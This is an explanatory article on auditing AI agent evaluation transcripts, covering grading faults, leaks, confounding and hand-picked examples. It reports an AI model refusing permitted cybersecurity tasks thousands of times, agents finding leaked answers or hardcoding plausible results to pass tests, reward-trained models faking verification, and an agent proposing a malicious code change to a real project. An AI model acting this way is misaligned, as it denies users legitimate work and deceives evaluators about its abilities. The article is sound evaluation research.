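AISI, the British institute, found errors in the other direction. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports on 6,390 traces from nine models, which each attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times per task. AISI doesn't name the models but labels them A1 to A4 and B1 to B5, with one letter for each of the two developers. The researchers read some failed runs, then used message counts, keyword searches and a language model that read the traces to measure how common the problems were.

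Model B4 had the worst problem. About 30% of its traces were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually typed its refusal into the tool for submitting flags. The scaffold treated each refusal as a wrong flag and let the run continue, so B4 called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

How much the refusals lowered B4's score depends on how they were spread across tasks. AISI counted a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeded. If a model has a 30% chance of success whenever it tries, it will solve 97% of tasks over ten attempts. If it refuses 30% of attempts at random, it will still solve about 91%. But if it refuses every attempt at 30% of the tasks, it will solve only 68%.

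B4's refusals were probably concentrated on certain tasks. In a sample of attempts at ten tasks that no model solved, B4 barely used the command line or Python on seven of them. AISI calls this a serious fault and thinks B4 might have achieved a much higher pass rate, but doesn't estimate how much higher.

Other models gave up more gradually. A1, B2 and B3 tried a task for a while, then declared it impossible, asked the user for help or wrote long messages of resignation, one of which began "My dearest friend". Every message was supposed to include a tool call, and the scaffold sent a prompt to continue whenever one didn't. B1, B2 and B3 called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages.

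Giving up is harder to interpret than refusing, because an agent that has run out of ideas may be right to stop, in which case the failure reflects its ability. AISI suggests that different prompts might have raised the rate of tool calls, but finding out whether the agents would also have solved more tasks requires running them again with new prompts. A3 and A4 had a less visible problem. They used hardly any reasoning tokens, even though AISI had set their reasoning to "high". Finding out whether fixing this would have helped them solve more tasks would also require another run.

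The methods didn't always agree. A keyword search found warnings about the developer's usage policy in 31% of B5's traces, while the model reader flagged almost nothing for B5. The reader had checked only 20 tasks, one message at a time, looking for particular statements. Someone who relied on it alone would have concluded that B5 had no problem with refusals.

Whether a refusal should lower the score depends on what the score is for. If a security company wants to know whether the public version of a model will help its staff, a refused task is a failure. If a government wants to know what an attacker could do after getting past the refusals, a refused run is closer to missing data.

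### When the marking is wrong

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. In late 2025, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored 42% on it with the standard scaffold and 78% with Claude Code, the company's own scaffold. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, Sayash Kapoor reports that the score rose to 95% after the researcher Nicholas Carlini pointed out errors in the grading.

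The benchmark's creators had tried to allow for small variations in the results. They ran every task three times by hand and accepted answers within a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of one more run 95% of the time. The usual formula for three runs with mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $d$ is

$$\bar{x} \pm 4.30\, d\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{3}} \approx \bar{x} \pm 5d.$$

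If all three runs give the same number, $d$ is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. An answer from a computer that rounds the last decimal place differently then counts as wrong. The same formula can be too lenient when the runs vary a lot, since five standard deviations is a wide margin.

Kapoor's team regraded eight tasks, some because of these intervals and others because the instructions had more than one valid reading. They removed a ninth because a dataset the paper needed was no longer online. The agent's score in Claude Code rose from 78% to 95%, so about three quarters of its original failures came from problems with the benchmark.

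These errors were hard to see when the benchmark was new and the best agents scored around 20%. If 17% of tasks have a marking fault, those tasks account for at most about a fifth of the failures of an agent that scores 20%, but they can account for three quarters of the failures of an agent that scores 78%. Reading failed traces is therefore most useful on a benchmark that agents have nearly solved.

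The 95% isn't comparable with older scores on the same leaderboard, because the team checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand and other agents may have lost marks to the same faults. Re-marking failures can raise a score but not lower it, so a full audit would also have to check the passes for wrong answers.

A scoring bug also caused HCAST, a set of software tasks that METR uses, to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%, according to Kirgis and colleagues. When METR later revised its tasks for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it removed 15 of the original 170 and changed the definitions of 40, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to pass by a shortcut. Faults in one set of tasks can evidently make scores too low or too high.

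### Harmful actions and a leaking scaffold

A corrected accuracy score still doesn't distinguish failures by how much harm they do. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. They used Docent to label 1,634 traces from three of the benchmarks. People checked a sample of the traces Docent flagged, which measures precision but not recall, so the counts could be too low.

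In some runs, agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. Web benchmarks typically score an error like this as zero, the same as declining to answer. If a declined booking costs an airline $5 in staff time and a charge to the wrong card costs it $500, an agent that makes one wrong charge in a hundred runs is as expensive as one that declines every time. A single score can't reflect this difference in cost unless someone decides how to weigh the harms. It's simpler to report harmful actions separately, with the number of runs checked.

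The traces also revealed errors in the accuracy figures. AssistantBench is a set of questions that agents answer by searching the web. In eight runs, the agent found the reference answer on Hugging Face or in a research paper. Those runs are 0.5% of the 1,634 traces, but the total covers three benchmarks, so the rate on AssistantBench alone must have been higher. On the other two, SciCode and CORE-Bench, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

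Other agents lost marks on AssistantBench because of its instructions. The instructions prohibited guessing, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld an answer even when it had found the right information. The benchmark also required a blank answer from an agent that had found nothing, while the scaffold required an answer and a separate "false" label. Some agents therefore explained why they were abstaining, and the grader marked the explanation as an answer.

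Across the three benchmarks, agents ran into an obstacle in their environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Many of those runs might have failed anyway, so this figure isn't an estimate of $f$ in the formula above.

The most expensive discovery was that a scaffold in the official code for τ-bench used some of the benchmark's own tasks as worked examples in its prompt. Kapoor and colleagues noticed the leak only after paying for the runs, and had to discard the results. The prompt is part of the trace, so comparing the examples in a single trace with the list of tasks could have exposed the problem. It makes sense to run a few tasks and read their traces in full, including the inputs, before paying for thousands more.

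### Four corrections for the same eleven answers

Once an audit has found passes that shouldn't count, the evaluator has to decide what to do with them. Anthropic had recorded a BrowseComp score of 86.81% for Opus 4.6 in a multi-agent setup. A better detection method then flagged 11 of the correct answers. Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and reran those 11 questions. The agent got eight right, so the score fell to 86.57%. The table compares this with three other ways of treating the same answers.

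| Treatment of the 11 answers | Score | What it assumes about the agent without the leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them as correct | 86.81% | It would have got all 11 right |
| Drop the questions | 86.69% | It would have done as well on them as on the others |
| Run them again without the leaks | 86.57% | The new attempts are typical |
| Mark them wrong | 85.94% | It would have got all 11 wrong |

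Running the flagged questions again is the best of these options because it measures whether the model can answer them instead of assuming it. For a second model, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.6 system card* reports that five of 11 flagged questions came out right on a new attempt, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. Across the two models, 13 of 22 came out right, so the scores would have been too low if every flagged answer had been marked wrong and too high if all had been left as correct.

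Flagged answers must also be treated the same way for every system in a comparison. Opus 4.6 working as a single agent had three flagged answers, which Anthropic marked wrong without rerunning the questions. It scored 83.73%, 2.8 points below the multi-agent version. The difference would have been 2.2 points if Anthropic had marked all flagged answers wrong for both versions.

Rerunning questions isn't always possible, for example when an outside evaluator has the traces but no longer has access to the model. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests finding and discarding the affected runs if there are only a few. If many runs break the rules, a model that reads the traces can mark them as failures during scoring. Evaluators should then tell the agents the rule. CAISI hadn't told agents in its Cybench prompts not to look up walkthroughs, but in its new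 CVE-Bench prompt it tells them that crashing the server by other means will count as a failure.

When cheating is common, whether it counts as success or failure can matter more than anything else about the evaluation. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model succeeds at tasks of that length half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a news report in eWeek (2026) gives METR's estimate as 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR doesn't consider its test reliable in the upper range, but publishing either number alone would still give a very misleading picture of the uncertainty.

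If the trace of a failed run contains a correct answer that the grader rejected, the evaluator can mark it right. If the agent refused the task, or a tool broke before the agent could do the work, there is no answer to re-mark, so the run needs a new attempt after someone has fixed the problem. Until then, the evaluator should report the number of such runs with the score.

A good note lets readers undo the correction if they disagree with it. Anthropic's change log for Opus 4.6 comes close. In it, Anthropic lists the old and new scores, the number of answers affected and how it treated them, and says it rechecked only the best single-agent configuration. The log also shows why corrections need dates. Anthropic had already reviewed every trace from another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, for leaked answers, but later found three more cases using a better method and lowered the score from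 53.1% to 53.0%.

Leaderboards can also carry notes, such as the one on the *CORE-Bench Hard* page that Opus 4.5's result depends on a different scaffold and on manual grading. Kirgis and colleagues would like a public registry of the known faults in each benchmark, since the findings are scattered across papers, blogs and social media.

Publishing the traces is even more useful because other people can make corrections themselves. When users of SWE-bench discovered that agents could find future fixes in a project's version history, they checked the public traces to see how much this had affected the leaderboard.

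### Would better benchmarks make this unnecessary?

One objection is that all these errors come from badly made tests. If a benchmark has no leaks and marks answers correctly, its score can be taken at face value, so perhaps evaluators should spend their time building better benchmarks instead of reading traces.

Repairing a benchmark protects every later run, not just the runs that somebody audits. For example, SWE-bench restores the tests before scoring, so a model's edits to them can't affect the score, and nobody has to read the trace to catch them. CAISI has responded to its own findings by running coding evaluations fully offline and limiting cybersecurity agents' internet access to installing software and visiting approved sites.

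But repairs can introduce new errors. Agents in CAISI's cybersecurity evaluations also used the internet legitimately, for example to read documentation, and blocking that could make them look less capable than they are. An old rule for CVE-Bench was also too broad. It told agents not to look up any more information about a weakness, although human researchers would normally download the source code and inspect it. Cutting off the internet isn't an option for a benchmark like BrowseComp.

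Kirgis and colleagues accept that a perfect benchmark wouldn't need log analysis, but argue that nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. The evidence supports them: Opus 4.6 got BrowseComp's answers even though they were encrypted, and running every CORE-Bench task by hand three times didn't prevent the marking errors. In both cases, someone had to look at what the agents had done to find out what needed fixing.

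If several audits of a benchmark find no problems, it's reasonable to read fewer traces in the next one. A more capable model or a new tool is a good reason to read more, because the agent may be able to complete tasks in ways that earlier agents couldn't.

### If the answer is right, why does the route matter?

Some people object that an agent has still fixed a bug if it finds a published fix, and that most users would be happy with that. A programmer who rewrote the code without checking whether someone had already solved the problem would be wasting time.

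Kirgis and colleagues reply that this confuses evaluation with use, since a success that depends on a feature of the test may not be repeatable after a small change. Some shortcuts also work outside the test. Someone with an out-of-date library can often install a newer version, so an agent that suggests this is helping. Other shortcuts are not available in real work, because a bug that nobody has fixed yet has no newer version to copy from, and a real research question has no encrypted answer key.

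Identifying a benchmark from the style of a question and decrypting its answers is an impressive and possibly worrying ability, but it isn't the one BrowseComp's score is supposed to measure. An evaluator can report it separately.

Results can also leave out what an agent did to other people during a run. In a 2026 cybersecurity evaluation, an agent proposed a malicious code change to a real open-source project on GitHub. AISI terminated all the runs within an hour of the alert. Over the following days, it used automated scanning and expert readers to check the full set of runs for similar incidents, which pass or fail results couldn't have revealed.

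## Testing whether a pattern in the traces explains success or failure

Labelled traces often show a difference between an agent's successes and its failures. For example, a search agent may check its answer against a second source more often in runs that succeed. Making the agent check more will help only if the checking contributed to those successes. The agent may instead check more when a task is already going well.

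### Prevalence by outcome and the risk ratio

The first step is to compare how common the behaviour is in successful and failed runs, which also tests the label. If a supposed cause of failure is more common in successful runs, Kirgis and colleagues suspect a badly written definition, a fault in the evaluation or another factor that affects the outcome more. When Kapoor and colleagues labelled traces for their leaderboard, they found at least one tool error in 97.7% of failed runs and in every successful run on the coding benchmark SciCode, so the presence of a tool error can't explain why agents failed there.

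A pattern can also be much more common in failed runs than in successful ones because of how it is defined. On AssistantBench, Kapoor and colleagues found an "environmental barrier", such as a browser crash, in 56% of failed runs and 2% of successful ones. Their definition required the run to have ended without a final answer, and such a run could hardly succeed.

To find out how much better runs do when they include a behaviour, an evaluator calculates the *risk ratio*:

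$$\text{RR} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{behaviour})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{no behaviour})}.$$

A risk ratio of 1 means that runs succeed equally often with and without the behaviour. Kapoor and colleagues calculated the ratio for two behaviours, pooling traces from 36 combinations of model and scaffold.

| Behaviour | Benchmark | Success with it | Success without it | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
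| Corrected an error | AssistantBench | 75.6% | 51.6% | 1.47 |
| Corrected an error | SciCode | 48.3% | 31.4% | 1.54 |
| Corrected an error | CORE-Bench | 28.8% | 9.7% | 2.97 |
| Verified a result | AssistantBench | 76.7% | 55.3% | 1.39 |
| Verified a result | SciCode | 50.2% | 26.9% | 1.87 |
| Verified a result | CORE-Bench | 30.0% | 26.5% | 1.13 |

One paper reports that runs in which the agent corrected an error were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed, although its detailed figures go no higher than about 3. Runs in which the agent verified a result were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. These figures support the paper's statement that verification is "correlated" with success, but not its statement elsewhere that agents "increase their likelihood of success" by verifying.

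Some of these ratios partly result from how the runs were labeled. On SciCode, a run counted as verified only if the agent wrote a test and its code passed. If an agent tested its code, found a fault and couldn't fix it, the run counted as unverified, which lowered the unverified group's success rate. For error correction, the comparison group includes both runs that had no errors and runs in which the agent never fixed an error. Leaving out the runs without errors would make the comparison more informative, but even then we would expect agents to do better after fixing an error than after failing to fix it.

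### How task difficulty can produce the whole effect

Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 easy tasks and 20 of 100 hard ones. It verifies its answer in 75 of the easy runs but only 25 of the hard ones, perhaps because it often runs out of steps on a hard task before it has an answer to verify. Suppose also that verification has no effect on the result.

| | Verified runs | Solved | Other runs | Solved |
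|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 75 | 60 (80%) | 25 | 20 (80%) |
| Hard tasks | 25 | 5 (20%) | 75 | 15 (20%) |
| All tasks | 100 | 65 (65%) | 100 | 35 (35%) |

The risk ratio is 1.86, almost the same as for verification on SciCode, even though verification does nothing. Difficulty is a *confounder* here because it affects both the behaviour and the outcome.

Task difficulty can also hide a real benefit. Suppose verification raises the chance of success by ten percentage points on every task, but the agent uses it in 25 of the easy runs and 75 of the hard ones. Verified runs then succeed 45% of the time and unverified runs 65%, so verification looks harmful even though it helps. The small risk ratio on CORE-Bench therefore isn't evidence that verification has little effect on that benchmark.

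Confounding by task difficulty has misled people about how the length of a trace relates to success. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) compared 9,374 traces from 19 coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Every agent's failed runs were longer on average than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%, but every agent also took more steps on harder tasks. When they compared runs on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, the successful runs were longer, at 44.0 steps against 39.6 for the failed ones.

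That doesn't prove that longer runs help. The agents that solve a given task tend to be the better ones, and they may take more steps on every task. Comparing runs of the same task removes the effect of difficulty but leaves the differences between agents. Each agent attempted each task only once, so Mehtiyev and Assunção couldn't compare an agent's successful and failed runs of the same task.

They argue that the order of an agent's steps predicts success better than their number. Agents that made their first edit later had higher overall success rates (a correlation of 0.68), as did agents that spent more of their steps on testing (0.50). But the correlations cover only 19 agents, and the agents studied most closely waited about as long before editing on simple tasks as on complex ones. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of late editing from the other things that make an agent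 good, especially its model. Making a weak model read for ten steps before it edits might not improve its success rate.

An association can still be useful for prediction, even if it isn't causal. Mehtiyev and Assunção, for example, suggest stopping runs early if the agent starts editing too soon. But it matters whether this warning works within a single agent. If an agent edits early in all its runs, the warning will identify a weak agent but not which of its runs will fail.

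### Comparing runs of the same agent on the same task

Repeated runs let an evaluator hold both the agent and the task constant. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary work on a desktop computer. The agent solved about 78% of tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times. For the roughly 42% of tasks that it solved in some runs but not others, an evaluator can compare the successful and failed runs directly.

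For each of those tasks, the evaluator takes the success rate of runs with the behaviour and subtracts the success rate of runs without it, then averages the differences. In the invented example, the difference is zero for both easy and hard tasks, so the apparent effect disappears.

People often pair runs from different models instead, because a stronger model succeeds at many tasks that a weaker one fails. Transluce's *Docent Agent* gives an example that compares failed runs by GPT-5.1 Codex with successful runs by GPT-5 Codex on the same tasks. The user then asks whether avoiding the failures was "material" to the success. That is the right question, but the answer is still a reader's judgement about a single pair.

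A larger study of search agents has the same weakness. For *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-Training to Obtain Them*, Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025) chose 500 questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly and Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model, got wrong. Language models compared the two traces for each question and condensed the reasons for success into four behaviours:

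- *Information verification*: checking a result against several sources and citing the evidence.
- *Authority evaluation*: noticing that sources conflict and preferring the more reliable one.
- *Adaptive search*: changing the search strategy in response to earlier results.
- *Error recovery*: recognizing an earlier mistake and correcting it.

Both models answered the same questions, but every success came from Gemini and every failure from Qwen. Any habit that Gemini has and Qwen lacks, including its writing style, would therefore seem to be linked to success. Adding Qwen's successes and Gemini's failures would help in a way that more pairs of this kind wouldn't, because a behaviour that matters should also distinguish successful runs from failed ones within each model. The researchers found that stronger models showed the four behaviours more often on three other benchmarks, but they compared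 only four models, which differed in many other ways.

Even with the same agent and the same task, success may cause the behaviour rather than result from it. On the lighthouse question, an agent that finds Marck's obituary on its second search has plenty of searches left to confirm it, while an agent that never finds the obituary has nothing to confirm. A fairer test would take only runs that had found a candidate answer by the same step, and compare those where the agent checked it with those where it didn't.

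### Regression with task effects

With many agents and tasks but few repeats, an evaluator can adjust for both using a regression. A common form is

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_i + b_j + c\,x_{ij},$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the chance that agent $j$ succeeds on task $i$, and $x_{ij}$ is 1 if the run includes the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The term $a_i$ accounts for how easy the task is and $b_j$ for how good the agent is. What remains is $c$, the association between the behaviour and success after adjusting for the other two.

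The result is an odds ratio, $e^c$, which people often misread as a risk ratio. The unadjusted figures of 65% and 35% from the invented example give a risk ratio of 1.86 but an odds ratio of 3.4. Reading the odds ratio as "3.4 times as likely to succeed" greatly exaggerates the difference.

For large samples, Kirgis and colleagues recommend mixed-effects or hierarchical models, which pull each task's estimated difficulty towards the average. This makes the estimates steadier when there are few runs per task, but the model then adjusts for only part of the difference in difficulty between tasks, so some confounding remains.

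A regression also can't adjust for unrecorded factors, such as a lucky first search. Adjusting for some recorded variables can hide a real effect. If checking a second source helps because it leads the agent to a better page, adjusting for whether the agent found that page will remove the benefit from the estimate. Kirgis and colleagues advise against making causal claims from these regressions unless the evaluation includes an experiment or something close to one.

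### Rerunning from an edited step

An evaluator can run that experiment by changing one step in a trace and letting the agent continue. In the unsupported lighthouse trace, the agent treated the location of Marck's office as the place of death. To test whether this misreading is why the agent failed to find support, the evaluator can replace the thought with "This page mentions an office in Orsholm, but not where Marck died" and see whether the agent then finds an obituary.

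The evaluator also has to rerun the agent from the same step without the edit. Otherwise, a failed run that succeeds after the edit will seem to confirm the explanation, even though the agent might have succeeded anyway. Suppose the agent finds the obituary in 14 of 20 edited runs and 9 of 20 unedited ones. The difference is 25 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 30 points either way, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 100 runs of each kind, the margin would be about 13 points.

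Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, used a controlled version of this method to test whether an early wrong answer makes later errors more likely. They first asked four open models questions without any evidence and kept each model's wrong answers. They then asked the questions again under two conditions, with passages that contained the right answer. The passages and their order were the same in both conditions, but in one the conversation already included the model's earlier mistake, stated as "The answer is" followed by the wrong name.

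Out of 523 questions, Nvidia's Nemotron lost 102 correct answers because of the earlier mistake and gained 18, so its accuracy fell by 16 points. The other three models' accuracy fell by two points or less. Someone who had read only Nemotron's traces might have concluded that search agents in general can't abandon an early answer.

When the outcomes are paired like this, *McNemar's test* shows whether the change is larger than chance would produce. It uses only the pairs whose outcome changed. If $b$ pairs changed in one direction and $c$ in the other, the statistic is

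$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

For Nemotron this gives 84²/120, or about 59, far above the usual threshold of 3.84. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use the same test to compare agents before and after a change, counting the tasks that became reliable and those that stopped being reliable.

An edit can change more than the evaluator intended. In a third condition, Pagadala and colleagues had the user insist on the wrong answer and ask the model to confirm it. Accuracy fell by 33 points for Nemotron and 13 for OpenAI's gpt-oss. But this condition changed the speaker, the wording and the request together, so the researchers couldn't tell which mattered. Similarly, the edited lighthouse thought both corrects the misreading and reminds the agent what to look for. A third set of runs with only the reminder would help separate the two effects.

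Anthropic's CHIVE pipeline automates some of this work. It looks for unexpected behaviour in transcripts, investigates each case by editing the prompt and measuring what changes, and writes an explanation. Anthropic describes these explanations as "often compelling" but doesn't treat them as ground truth, and uses the measured outcomes to evaluate other tools.

### Changing what the agent has to work with

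If the suspected cause is outside the model, the evaluator can change the environment and run the tasks again. Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts* describes using Docent to find that agents were trying to use software packages missing from InterCode, a benchmark often used to assess cyber risk. Adding the packages raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%, a net gain equal to about 30% of the earlier failures. An evaluator couldn't have measured this gain by counting the failed runs that mentioned a missing package, because some of those runs would have failed even with the package.

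Unclear instructions are another possible cause. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the OSWorld tasks to make the criteria for success explicit, and the success rate of their GPT-5 agent rose from 57.6% to 68.1%. They based the new instructions on the grading scripts and tried not to make the tasks trivial, but some of the gain could still have come from extra help in the instructions.

Changing a search agent's environment can show whether it failed to find the right page or failed to use it. Pagadala and colleagues tested this with Nemotron on 26 questions and Qwen3.5 on 25, all from a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents. In some runs, they placed a page containing the answer at the top of the first search results, where the agent could see its title and a short preview but had to choose to open it. In others, they put the decisive passage in the agent's instructions.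 As a control, they gave agents a passage that didn't settle the question.

| Change in accuracy (95% interval) | Qwen3.5 | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| Right page placed first, compared with ordinary search | +22 points (6 to 38) | +10 points (−4 to 25) |
| Decisive passage supplied, compared with ordinary search | +57 points (43 to 70) | +26 points (10 to 42) |
| Decisive passage supplied, compared with the control passage | +51 points (35 to 66) | +22 points (8 to 40) |

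Placing the right page in the agents' results helped much less than supplying the passage, so the page's absence wasn't the only reason they failed. The traces suggest another likely reason, which is that the agents opened a decisive source in only about 40% of runs even when the page was at the top of the list.

In 19 of 51 runs with the decisive passage, Nemotron also kept searching until it reached its limit of 20 rounds and then returned nothing. It was right in 21 of the 26 runs where it gave a readable answer. That 81% may be too high an estimate of how well it uses evidence, because it leaves out the runs in which the agent never answered, and those may have been harder.

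The samples are small, and the models had already answered these questions wrongly without searching, but the results are still a useful warning about what to repair. In a separate test on 100 questions, the researchers returned 20 results per search instead of 5. The share of documents containing the answers that the agents found rose by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, with an interval from −5 to 6. A developer who had seen that successful runs usually retrieve the right page might have expected a much larger gain.

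### Making the agent behave that way

The most direct test of whether a behaviour helps is to make the agent do it more often, and the simplest way to do that is to tell it to. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had a language model compare an agent's successful and failed runs on a task and write a plan for the agent's next attempts. The GPT-5 agent's success rate rose from 68.1% to 71.0%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 73.1% to 71.3%. The researchers suspect that Claude tends to solve tasks by writing code, and that the model comparing the runs couldn't see everything the code had changed, so its plan may have been based on an incomplete record.

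Jin, Paladugu and Xiong trained their four behaviours into small models. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on Gemini traces that showed all four behaviours, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. For comparison, they repeated the process with other selections of Gemini's traces, keeping the total number of training steps the same. The scores are averages over three benchmarks.

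| Traces used for fine-tuning | Average steps per trace | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.9% |
| Random selection | 4.6 | 18.4% |
| Correct answers only | 3.9 | 20.0% |
| All four behaviours | 6.8 | 22.3% |
| All four behaviours, correct answers only | 5.9 | 23.6% |
| All four behaviours, wrong answers only | 7.6 | 23.5% |

In the last row, a model that learned from traces ending in wrong answers did as well as one that learned from traces ending in right answers, so something about how Gemini searched was useful whether or not its answers were right. These comparisons are much better evidence than the original 500 pairs because they all start with the same model and use traces from the same source.

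It's less clear that the four behaviours were responsible. Traces that show all of them are also longer, and the models trained on them went on to search more, so the benefit could have come from persistence. Training on equally long traces without the behaviours would test this, but the researchers didn't do that.

The smaller differences may also be noise. The third selection from the bottom mixes right and wrong answers, so one would expect its score to fall between those of the last two, but it is more than a point below both. The 2.3-point advantage over training on correct answers is therefore not very reliable. With a smaller set of traces chosen only for information verification, the final score was 17.4%, slightly below the score for random traces, although the random set was twice as large.

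Ordinary reinforcement learning, without any fine-tuning, raised the model's score on the GAIA questions from 3.9% to 16.3% (11.7% in another of the paper's comparisons). Yet the share of traces with error recovery fell from 39.7% to 11.2%, and authority evaluation also became less common. The model may have made fewer errors to correct, but it evidently didn't need to show more of these behaviours to improve.

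Finally, the researchers added a small bonus to the reward for each behaviour that appeared in a trace. Information verification rose from 28% of traces to 67%, and error recovery from 40% to 87%. But the GAIA score reached only 7.8%, about half of what the model had achieved with a reward for correct answers alone. Jin, Paladugu and Xiong suspect that the model had learned to write text that looked like verification and error recovery without doing the work that makes them useful.

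## Where hand-picked examples mislead, and how to choose examples for a report

Most reports on traces print a few of them. Whoever chooses them has usually seen hundreds and picks ones that stand out. Suppose each trace has a 1% chance of looking remarkable, perhaps because a lucky guess looks like insight or a clumsy phrase looks like a confession. A set of 1,000 traces will then contain about ten of these. The chance that it contains none is about 1 in 23,000, so anyone who looks for a quotable trace will almost certainly find one, whatever the model is like.

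Examples also hide differences in frequency. If one agent invents sources in 1% of its runs and another in 0.1%, 10,000 runs of each will give about 100 cases for the first and 10 for the second. A report that prints three cases from each will make them look equally bad.

### How an example goes wrong

The simplest mistake is to pick traces because they are striking. Such traces are unusual almost by definition, but readers will assume they are typical unless told otherwise.

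Papers that introduce a new method often show it succeeding on a question where an older method fails. *SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a search agent trained to track whether its evidence came from memory or from a search. In the paper's opening figure, an earlier kind of agent fills a gap in its search results with an invented fact, while the SOAR agent searches again. This pair alone would show very little, but the figure also gives the rate at which each agent fabricated evidence, which was 16.0% for Search-R1 and 4.2% for SOAR. If the two agents' fabrications were independent, then out of 1,000 questions, only Search-R1 would fabricate on about 153 and only SOAR would on about 35. A supporter of Search-R1 could use any of those 35 questions to make a figure that favors Search-R1.

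A quotation can mislead because of where it stops. In the unsupported lighthouse trace, the agent writes, "Marck died in Orsholm. I should confirm this." Printed alone, those sentences make the agent look careful. But it next writes that the sources have confirmed it, which is false.

People also read human motives into ordinary phrases. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, counted phrases that suggest a model is reconsidering its work, and one of their false positives was "check again". The model was trying values of $k$ one after another, and the phrase referred to testing the next value if one didn't work, rather than to rechecking earlier work.

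The last fault is presenting an example with nothing to compare it to. If an agent writes "Wait" and then gets the right answer, the reader also needs to know how often it writes "Wait" and gets the answer wrong, and how often it gets the answer right without writing "Wait".

### DeepSeek's "aha moment"

Several of these faults meet in one of the best-known printed traces. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a *base model*, which is a model trained only to continue text. DeepSeek didn't first train it on worked solutions. The paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), prints part of a response by an intermediate version of R1-Zero. The problem was to find the sum of the real solutions, for $a>1$, of

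$$\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x.$$

The model squares both sides, squares them again and reaches an equation in $x^4$. After a cut in the text, it writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then starts to re-evaluate its work step by step.

In the caption, DeepSeek says that the model had learned to rethink in an anthropomorphic tone, and that this was an aha moment for the researchers too, who had witnessed "the power and beauty of reinforcement learning". Elsewhere in the paper, "aha moment" refers to a point in training when the model suddenly began to use the word "wait" more. Showing that something happened in one response takes different evidence from showing a trend over thousands of training steps.

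The excerpt doesn't show much of an insight. After the "aha", the model starts again and repeats its earlier steps, squaring both sides, isolating the inner root and proposing to square again. The excerpt ends there, without an answer. A better approach is to set $y=\sqrt{a+x}$, so that $x^2=a-y$ and $y^2=a+x$. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $(y-x)(y+x)=x+y$. Since $x+y$ is positive, $y=x+1$, and the problem reduces to the quadratic $x^2+x+1-a=0$. R1-Zero may have found something like this in the part that DeepSeek cut.

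The pool was also large, at about 5.3 million responses. Training ran for 10,400 steps, and at each step the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions. A kind of response that occurs once in a million would have turned up about five times.

DeepSeek also counted words. According to the January 2026 revision of the paper, a set of ten words including "wait", "mistake", "but" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent as at the start of training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. However, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, and responses immediately became much longer, which gives any word more chances to appear.

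Liu and colleagues found that, on 500 maths problems, the average correct response grew from about 620 characters for the base model to about 4,970 for R1-Zero, an eightfold increase. If the responses DeepSeek counted grew by roughly as much, the ten words became no more frequent per page, and possibly less frequent. "Wait" is an exception because it hardly appeared at first.

### The same words before training

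Within days of R1-Zero's release, several groups reported aha moments in smaller models they had trained in a similar way. *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) questioned these reports in early February. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) reports that Liu and colleagues found self-reflection as early as epoch 0, before training had begun to change the model. It also mentions a replication by another group in which the model learned to correct itself but never used the human-sounding tone. Self-reflective wording is therefore not a reliable sign that training has taught a model to correct itself.

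The February study didn't include DeepSeek's base model, so the same group ran it on 500 maths problems in March. The model wrote "Aha!" while working on one of them, and in another response it wrote "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." A model trained on human writing can evidently produce such remarks without any reinforcement learning.

These examples are hand-picked too, but they only have to show that a base model can write this way. Liu and colleagues also counted how often the models reflected, and found that R1-Zero did so more often than its base model.

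They then tested whether R1-Zero's answers were more accurate when it reflected. They took questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts, collected 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate. This gives little support to the idea that reflection makes R1-Zero accurate.

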